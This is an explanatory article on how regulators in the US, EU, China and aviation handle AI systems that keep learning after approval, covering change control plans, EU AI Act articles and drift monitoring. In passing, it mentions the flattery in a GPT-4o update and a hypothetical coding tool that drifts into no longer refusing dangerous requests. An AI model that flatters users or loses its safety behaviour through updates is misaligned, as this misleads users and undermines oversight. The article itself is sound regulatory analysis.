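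Afdideh and colleagues built software to make such decisions systematically. It compares each retrained model with both a minimum score and a fixed reference. In one trial, a retrained model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, detected 70.2% of cases. This was above the 66% minimum, but the software sent the model for clinical review because it scored 2.1 percentage points below the original, and the largest drop allowed was 1.5.

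The software also monitors changes in the patients whose data it receives. In a test on real data from two hospitals, it detected every batch of at least 500 patients from the second hospital, with no false alarms on batches from the first. It missed some smaller batches. It can't detect a change in how measurements relate to illness, such as when a new treatment makes a once-dangerous reading harmless.

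### Few plans, and mostly locked devices

Most AI medical devices don't have a predetermined change control plan. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The plans are becoming more common in radiology. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* counted 34 AI devices with plans by April 2026, 22 of them cleared in 2025. None of these devices' public summaries described continuous monitoring or how much drift would lead to retraining. The full plans may contain these details, but doctors and patients can't check whether they do.

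A plan can cover automatic updates. At a 2025 webinar, recorded in FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), an official confirmed that the guidance applies to devices that learn continuously. The agency advises manufacturers to set clear boundaries for such updates and to discuss them before applying. But Afdideh and colleagues report that manufacturers generally lock their devices after authorisation. There may be exceptions, though there seems to be no well-documented example of an authorised device that changes its own model while treating patients.

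Fibresolve, which helps to diagnose a lung disease, is more typical. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how its manufacturer retrained a locked model under a plan and tested it against the original targets for sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the device identifies, and specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it rules out. The device learned from new data, but in a separate step that people controlled.

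China's regulator is stricter. It doesn't allow a medical device to learn while in use, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. Manufacturers can retrain a model on new data, but if its performance becomes significantly better or worse than the registered version's, they must submit it for review.

### The EU AI Act and systems that continue to learn

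The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and medical devices. Before sale, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, which Article 3(23) defines as a change that the provider did not plan in the initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

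Systems that continue to learn have an exception for changes that the provider has "pre-determined" at the initial assessment and described in the technical documentation. These changes "shall not constitute a substantial modification", according to myctrl.tools' copy of *Article 43.4*. The European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the provider must have assessed the changes at that time.

Suppose a hiring tool scores applicants on ten factors. The provider could write a plan that lets the tool change each factor's weight by up to 10%, and test the tool within those limits. The tool could then learn from employers' decisions within the limits without a new assessment. If it started to use applicants' home addresses, that change would fall outside the plan, and the provider would have to assess whether it affected compliance.

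Article 15(4) deals with feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence what it learns next. If the hiring tool favours graduates of one university, employers may hire more of them, and learning from those decisions may strengthen the tool's bias. Providers must eliminate this kind of risk or reduce it as far as possible. The duty concerns biased outputs, so it wouldn't clearly cover a coding tool that gradually stopped refusing dangerous requests.

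Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime, and Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents. A recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu describes this monitoring as a way to "more efficiently and timely" address risks from systems that continue to learn.

These duties don't apply yet. A July 2026 regulation amended the Act, and Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the changes. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the postponed dates for high-risk systems as December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and lending, and August 2, 2028, for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

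*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how much detail a provider must give about predetermined changes. A description such as "The system will adapt to its users" would permit almost anything, while exact limits on each factor could prevent useful learning. The level of detail is especially important because, for most high-risk uses outside regulated products, the provider assesses its own system. In the United States, by contrast, the FDA reviews a device manufacturer's plan before authorising it.

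Medical devices in the EU must also comply with a separate law, the Medical Device Regulation, which has no equivalent of the FDA's plans. According to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, the reform would introduce them, but only for changes the manufacturer can anticipate, and manufacturers of innovative systems often can't anticipate changes. For now, the cost of reassessment often leads manufacturers to sell a static model.

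### General-purpose models between releases

A general-purpose model such as the one behind ChatGPT isn't automatically a high-risk system, so Article 43(4) may not apply to it. It probably wouldn't apply to CodeBot, the hypothetical coding assistant, either. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Article 53 requires providers to keep technical documentation up to date. Article 55 also requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks (those that could affect society on a large scale) and report serious incidents. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat further training by the same provider as part of the same model's life, even after release, so these duties continue.

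The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how developers can meet these duties. Those who sign it agree to monitor the model in use and to run lighter evaluations between full risk assessments, at chosen points such as after a certain time or when the model gains new tools. If they have reason to think their safety case no longer holds, they must update their report to the EU's AI Office. For their most capable models, they must update it at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed in relevant ways.

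This approach doesn't depend on listing future changes in advance, which suits a general-purpose model. But it focuses on severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, so a change like the flattery in the GPT-4o update might not require a new report.

### Learning in the cockpit

Aviation regulators have been more cautious about software that learns than about pilots who do. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers models trained in advance and frozen at approval, and offers no way to approve a model that keeps learning in flight. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety separates "learned" AI, which stays the same in use, from "learning" AI, which continues to change, because the two need different methods of assurance.

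An aircraft manufacturer can collect data from flights, train a new version on the ground and seek approval for it. A captain, by contrast, learns on every flight and takes another check within months. This difference in treatment seems reasonable, because regulators have decades of evidence about how pilots' skills change and hardly any about how a learning flight system would change.

### When an envelope of change is enough

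The medical plans and Article 43(4) both allow a range of changes to be approved along with the starting version. This works well for a device with one job and a clear measure of success. For example, the manufacturer of a patient monitor can say which number should improve, which must not fall, and how it will measure both.

Nobody can list everything a general-purpose assistant might learn from its users, but a developer could specify what must stay the same, such as refusing to help with biological weapons, and let the rest vary. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues propose provable limits on updates and suggest that regulators might accept such proofs as evidence of safety. Limits of this kind could eventually help to enforce the developer's specification, but until then the envelope of permitted changes is only as reliable as the tests that define it.

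Frequent learning also makes a device harder to test. A manufacturer that retrains a device twice a year can collect fresh test data each time, but would probably have to reuse the same data if the device changed after every patient. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will keep reused test data from biasing the results.

Whether a rule applies can also depend on how a system stores what it learns. The FDA's guidance on automatic updates refers to changes in the AI model, which wouldn't obviously include new notes in an agent's memory. The EU wording is broader because it covers changes to the system and its performance. Recital 128 describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which could plausibly include memory. This difference in wording could become important because most of today's AI products store what they learn as text.

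Regular checks like those for pilots don't require regulators to predict what a system will learn, but they are only reliable if the system doesn't change too much between checks. At its published rate, Cursor's Tab model would go through more than 2,000 training steps between six-monthly checks. A regulator could instead require a check after a certain number of updates, or use the drift limits that Barez proposes. Aviation already has a rule based on experience as well as the calendar. US airline pilots who haven't made three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days must requalify before they fly passengers again.
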